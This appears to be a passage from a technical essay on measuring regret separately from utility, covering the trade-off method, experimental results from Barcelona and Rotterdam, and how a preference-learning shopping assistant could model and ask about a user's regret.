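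Discounting the shopper's expected regret makes more sense when she has little experience of the decision or when a salesman has just asked her to imagine the worst. If she has never had a washing machine break down after declining cover, her £25 is a guess about a feeling, and the studies of real-life decisions suggest that such guesses are often too high. Sevdalis and Harvey conclude that people should discount the regret they anticipate when they make a decision. An assistant would need evidence about the particular kind of choice to know how much to discount. If the choice is whether to follow advice, the assistant may instead need to raise her estimate of how much she would regret following it.

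Removing regret from inferred preferences is easiest to justify when nobody will feel it. If an assistant chooses between hundreds of nearly identical phone contracts that its user will never look at, she won't reproach herself for rejecting offers she never considered. The same applies when a paid rater prefers an answer because she imagines how somebody else would regret ignoring it, since her guess is poor evidence of what the person who asked would feel.

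Regret caused by how a seller presents the options is a harder case, because the person may really feel it. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues asked people to pick one of 36 blocks that might contain a prize. On some rounds, people first had to shortlist a few blocks, which didn't affect their chances but increased their regret after a loss by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar game, highlighting a few "hot" numbers also increased regret.

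If an assistant gave full weight to regret of this kind, a seller could make a policy seem more valuable just by making the offer harder to forget. But leaving regret out of the assistant's calculations would not stop the shopper from feeling it after refusing an offer. With her permission, the assistant could block sales offers for breakdown cover and tell her about a policy only if it was worth more than its price without counting regret. She would then keep her £60, and if the machine flooded the kitchen, she would have no refused offer to regret.

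## Methods for separating regret from utility

An assistant can discount or remove a person's regret only if it knows how much regret influenced her choice, and purchases alone rarely show this. Economists have designed questions that measure this better. The most useful method first recovers the utility function $u$, whatever the shape of the regret function $Q$.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the trade-off method. Bleichrodt and colleagues showed that the method also works for people who feel regret.

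The person compares two gambles on the same event, which has probability $p$. If the event happens, the first gamble pays $x_0$ and the second pays $x_1$. Otherwise the first pays $R$ and the second pays a smaller amount, $r$. The experimenter adjusts $x_1$ until the person finds the two gambles equally good. Baillon and colleagues set $p$ at one third, $x_0$ at €20, $R$ at €16 and $r$ at €11. Students who chose the second gamble would therefore get €5 less if the event did not happen, and the $x_1$ that made up for this averaged €33. The experimenter then replaces $x_0$ with $x_1$, keeps $R$ and $r$ fixed, finds the $x_2$ that makes the gambles equally good again, and repeats this up to $x_5$.

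The experimenter finds these amounts by narrowing the range through a series of choices, so participants don't have to name them. In an example from Bleichrodt and colleagues, a person turns down the second gamble when $x_1$ is €26, takes it at €46 and €36, and turns it down at €31 and €34. The experimenter then records €35, the midpoint between €34 and €36.

Regret theory turns the first two answers into these equations:

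$$p\,Q\big(u(x_1)-u(x_0)\big) = (1-p)\,Q\big(u(R)-u(r)\big)$$

$$p\,Q\big(u(x_2)-u(x_1)\big) = (1-p)\,Q\big(u(R)-u(r)\big)$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Since $Q$ always rises with the utility difference, it can give the same value twice only if the differences are the same:

$$u(x_2)-u(x_1) = u(x_1)-u(x_0)$$

This holds whether $Q$ is straight, convex or concave. The amounts $x_0$ to $x_5$ are therefore equally spaced in utility, and if we set $u(x_0)$ at 0 and $u(x_5)$ at 1, each step adds 0.2. In Rotterdam the average amounts were €20, €33.00, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40. The steps range from €12.50 to €15.40, so utility was nearly linear in money.

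### From utility to the regret function

The same amounts then serve as a ruler for measuring $Q$. One gamble pays $x_4$ if the event happens and $x_0$ otherwise, and the other pays $x_3$ if it happens and $z$ otherwise. The experimenter looks for the $z$ that makes them equally good. If we give a utility difference of one step a weight of 1, so that $Q(0.2)=1$, the answer implies

$$Q\big(u(z)\big) = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

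When $p$ is three quarters, the weight is 3, so a linear $Q$ would require three steps of utility and put $z$ at €60.90. The average answer was only €42.70, about 1.8 steps above €20. A difference of 1.8 steps therefore counted three times as much as a difference of one step, as regret aversion predicts.

A learner that assumed expected utility would instead infer from the same answer that going from €20 to €42.70 is worth three times as much as going from €60.90 to €75.60, so each euro matters almost twice as much at the lower amounts. It would then predict that the students are much more cautious about money than the trade-off measurements suggest.

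These are the main results of the two studies, with an exponent of 1 for a straight line:

| | Barcelona, first measurement | Barcelona, second measurement | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility exponent, average of individuals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Regret exponent, fitted to the group's data | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| Regret exponent, average of individuals | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.37 |
| People with a convex curve | 37 of 42 | 41 of 46 | 35 of 50 |

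In their Barcelona study, published in 2010, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the same students twice with different amounts and probabilities. The Rotterdam curve plots regret against the amount $z$ instead of its utility, which makes little difference when utility is almost proportional to money.

The evidence for regret is weaker than the table suggests, because prospect theory can explain the answers too. In that theory, the answer gives the weight $w$ that a person attaches to the probability $p$:

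$$w(p) = \frac{u(z)}{u(x_4)-u(x_3)+u(z)}$$

On this reading, the average answer of €42.70 means that students treated a 75 per cent chance as if it were about 64 per cent. The first stage of the method gives the same $u$ under either theory, so a learner's estimate of $u$ is more reliable than its estimate of regret.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the two theories with a question in which $p$ was one half. Regret theory then predicts that $z$ equals $x_1$, whatever the shape of $Q$. The averages were close, at €30.70 against €32.20 in the first measurement and €25.90 against €26.70 in the second. But the researchers had excluded the people whose answers to this question differed most from the prediction. With everyone included, one of two statistical tests showed a significant difference in the first measurement.

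The form of the question also affects the result. In another experiment, reported in a 2007 draft, Bleichrodt and colleagues asked 56 students in effect for probabilities instead of amounts. For most of them, $Q$ was concave for the smallest differences and convex only for larger ones. The researchers suspected that people started from 50 per cent and adjusted too little. Asking for probabilities can also exaggerate regret aversion, because errors that are equally likely in either direction make $Q$ look more convex than it is. In one version of the question, a true answer of 0.70 implies a weight of 2.33, while answers of 0.65 and 0.75 imply weights of 1.86 and 3, which average 2.43.

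### One person at a time

The method is much less reliable for individuals, and a shopping assistant needs to know about its own user. Among the 34 people in Barcelona whose curve was convex both times, the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.02 for regret exponents and −0.13 for utility exponents. A person's first result was therefore almost useless for predicting whether she would be more or less regret averse than others the second time.

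Every answer becomes part of the next question, so errors build up. In a simulation for the 2007 draft, errors of about a quarter of a step hardly changed the group's median utilities. For one person, though, five independent errors of that size add up to more than half a step by $x_5$. *Asymmetric noise and systematic biases* (2020) shows that the method can also give a systematically wrong utility function if people err more in one direction than the other.

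Both research teams also repeated the first question at the end to check whether people had overstated early amounts to improve their later gambles, as Loewenfeld suspected. In Barcelona the average answer rose from €34.60 to €37.30 in one measurement and fell from €28.50 to €28.30 in the other. Neither change was significant, and the Rotterdam team found no difference either.

The largest test of the method was much less favourable to regret theory. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, recruited about 1,000 people online. Some chose between amounts of money, and others between treatments offering different numbers of months to live. Many participants misunderstood the task or gave answers that made no sense, and the researchers could analyse regret for only 312. Judged by the area under the curve, 181 had a convex $Q$ and 131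 a concave one. When the researchers instead compared the slopes of different parts of the curves, 51 were convex, 84 were concave and the rest were unclear.

Andersson and colleagues found similar results for health and money. None of the personal characteristics they recorded predicted a participant's attitude to regret, so a learner probably cannot guess it from a user's age or income. In a 2025 version of the paper, they again conclude that most individuals do not choose as regret theory with a convex $Q$ predicts.

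### Moving outcomes between states

A learner can also offer the same two options twice, with their outcomes paired differently across states. When both options have the same odds, the learner can tell from the choices which way $Q$ curves, even without knowing $u$.

The design assumes that rearranging the outcomes changes only the comparisons between them, so a learner can mistake event splitting, an effect of the layout or the pull of striking payoffs for regret. In Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiments, the average effect was in the opposite direction to regret aversion. Andersson and colleagues report that immediate feedback made no significant difference in those experiments. If the participants had been trying to avoid regret, we might expect feedback to matter.

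### Hiding the rejected result

To measure the size of regret, an experimenter can offer the same choice with and without news of the rejected option. Suppose a woman's utility is proportional to money, and she can have £10 for certain or an even chance of a larger prize. If she will see the gamble's result either way, she takes it when the prize is at least £20. If she will see the result only by taking the gamble, she wants at least £26. In the model of Cerrone and colleagues, regret is $\kappa$ times the shortfall, so

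$$0.5 \times 26 - 0.5 \times \kappa \times 10 = 10$$

and $\kappa$ is 0.6. She expects missing out on £10 to feel as bad as losing another £6.

This calculation assumes that she cares about learning the result only because of regret. If she is also curious, and seeing the result is worth £1 to her, she will accept a prize of £24 when the result would otherwise stay hidden. The experimenter would then estimate $\kappa$ at 0.4. If she were curious enough, the estimate would be negative. She may also imagine the result when she cannot see it and feel some of the regret anyway.

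Outside the laboratory, the learner also needs to know what other people are doing. Cerrone and colleagues describe Anne, who can order a reliable plate of spaghetti or a risotto that is sometimes delicious and sometimes tasteless. When she eats alone, she orders the spaghetti and never finds out how good the risotto was. If her friend Barry orders the risotto, she will find out, so she may order it too, even though her values haven't changed. A farmer deciding whether to try a new crop is in a similar position, because he will learn how well it grows if his neighbours plant it.

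### Advice to someone else

An experimenter could compare a person's own choices with her advice to others, since she will not have to live with the results of that advice. Suppose the shopper would pay up to £60 for the breakdown policy but would advise a friend with the same machine and savings to pay no more than £35. The £25 difference might measure the regret she expects to feel.

The comparison assumes that she applies her own values to her friend and has no feelings about the advice. If she would feel guilty when her friend's kitchen flooded, she might advise paying up to £45, and the experimenter would estimate her regret at £15. If she takes her friend's money less seriously than her own, she might say £25, and the estimate would rise to £35. Making the advice anonymous would reduce her fear of blame, but not the chance that she is careless or imagines her friend's regret.

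### A model that estimates both

A reward learner could put regret theory inside the usual logistic formula and estimate a person's utilities and regret together. For person $i$, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ would be

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(-\beta_i \sum_s p(s)\,Q_i\big(u_i(a_s)-u_i(b_s)\big)\Big)}$$

$\beta_i$ measures how consistently person $i$ chooses. The simplest regret function is $Q_i(d)=d^{k_i}$ for gains, with $Q_i(-d)=-Q_i(d)$. If $k_i$ is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with expected utility as the score. Values above 1 represent regret aversion, and values below 1 represent a preference for the option that more often gives the better outcome. The utility function $u_i$ could be a power function with its own exponent for money, or a weighted sum of features, such as progress and distance from pedestrians, for a robot's behaviour.

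Tung and colleagues have tried this kind of joint estimation with prospect theory for a simulated robot. Their learner required only the range of results for each action separately. A regret learner would also require data on which result of turning left goes with which result of slowing down. The simulator would have to run both actions among the same pedestrians with the same random movements, and the person comparing the actions would need to see the paired results.

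*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* proposes RePO, a method for training chatbots. RePO cannot supply the missing regret term, because an answer's score does not depend on which answer the person rejected.

### Data that the joint model needs

If the training data contain only insurance purchases, many combinations of $u_i$ and $k_i$ will fit them equally well. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* reports a similar problem with prospect theory. When every outcome was a loss, a strong dislike of losses had the same effect on choices as greater consistency in choosing, so the researchers could not tell the two apart. They replaced these two parameters with separate measures of consistency for gains and for losses.

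Mixing different kinds of question would help:

| Data | What they help to determine | Status with reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off questions | $u_i$ | Proposal |
| Options with the same odds, outcomes rearranged | Whether $k_i$ is above or below 1 | Proposal |
| The same choice with the rejected result shown or hidden | How strong the expected regret is | Proposal |
| Own choices compared with advice | How strong the expected regret is | Proposal |
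| Many comparisons between risky actions | Values and prospect-theory distortions together | Tried in simulation |

The learner should also repeat some questions to estimate $\beta_i$. It should fix the utilities of two outcomes, because otherwise it could double every utility and adjust $\beta_i$ to get the same predictions.

Some of these questions take a lot of time to answer. In the online study by Andersson and colleagues, people who finished answered about 35 questions about gambles, and few shoppers would do this before buying a washing machine. A developer who wanted a language model to answer for shoppers would have to check it against real people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the correlation between human choices and those of any leading model was at most 0.42, though the models dated from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

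Even a perfect estimate of $Q$ would not show how bad regret feels. Suppose a person feels regret $f(d)$ over a shortfall of $d$ and takes no pleasure in having chosen well. When she sees both results, $Q(d)$ is proportional to $d + f(d)$. If a shortfall of 4 counts eight times as much as a shortfall of 1, her regret could be 0 for the small shortfall and 4 for the large one, giving totals of 1 and 8. Her choices would be the same if her regret were 1 and 12, giving totals of 2 and 16.

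Hidden results can separate these cases, so the learner should replace the sum in the joint model with one that takes account of what she will find out:

$$\sum_s p(s)\Big[u(a_s)-u(b_s) + \phi_A\,f\big(u(a_s)-u(b_s)\big) - \phi_B\,f\big(u(b_s)-u(a_s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_A$ is the chance that she learns $A$'s result after choosing $B$, and $\phi_B$ is the chance that she learns $B$'s result after choosing $A$. The function $f$ is zero unless she has missed something better. If both chances are 1, this is the original model with $Q(d) = d + f(d)$. When she can avoid one of the results, the corresponding regret disappears, and the change in her choices shows how large it was.

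### Keeping the uncertainty

When several explanations fit the data about equally well, the learner should assign a probability to each instead of choosing the one that fits slightly better. A Bayesian learner does this by starting with a distribution of regret exponents for the whole population and updating it for each person.

The Barcelona correlations suggest that one person's measurement should count for little. Suppose the average exponent in a population is 1.7 and one woman's measured exponent is 3. The higher of the study's two correlations between repeated measurements was 0.15. With that correlation, a standard correction for unreliable measurements puts her estimate at about 1.9, only 15 per cent of the way from the average to her own result. Asking her more questions would make her measurement more reliable, so it would count for more.

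The remaining uncertainty affects what the assistant should buy. In an earlier example, a woman would pay up to £4.46 for a policy against a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100. If regret explains this, the policy is worth only £1 to her when she won't feel regret. If large losses really are that bad for her, it is worth £4.46. Suppose the assistant finds the two explanations equally likely and the policy costs £2. Buying it loses £1 under the first explanation and gains £2.46 under the second, an average gain of 73p. An assistant that acted only on the regret explanation would turn the policy down.

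### Using the separated estimates

The assistant can maximise the expected value of $u$ alone if the user will never look at the options, but if she will look, it can subtract the regret she is likely to feel. To estimate that regret, the assistant would have to ask her how she felt after similar decisions, because her choices reveal only the regret she expects.

Sometimes the assistant should ask before it acts. Knowing which explanation of the £4.46 was right would raise its average gain from 73p to £1.23, because it would buy the £2 policy only when large losses were the reason. A gain of 50p hardly justifies interrupting her, but the answer would be worth £50 if the assistant faced a hundred such decisions.

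The assistant could ask a question for which the two explanations predict different answers, such as whether she would accept an even chance of winning £120 or losing £100. She should accept if regret explains her insurance purchase and refuse if concern about large losses does. The assistant could ask about a similar bet later, in case her first answer was a mistake.

Questions about gambles can't show whether the shopper wants her regret to count, so the assistant has to ask her directly. It could tell her that she seems willing to pay £35 to avoid the repair bill and roughly another £25 to avoid blaming herself, and ask whether to include the second amount. She might want it included for things in her own kitchen but not for phone contracts. The assistant should ask when no salesman is waiting for an answer, because asking how she would feel if the kitchen flooded could make her more afraid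 of refusing the policy.
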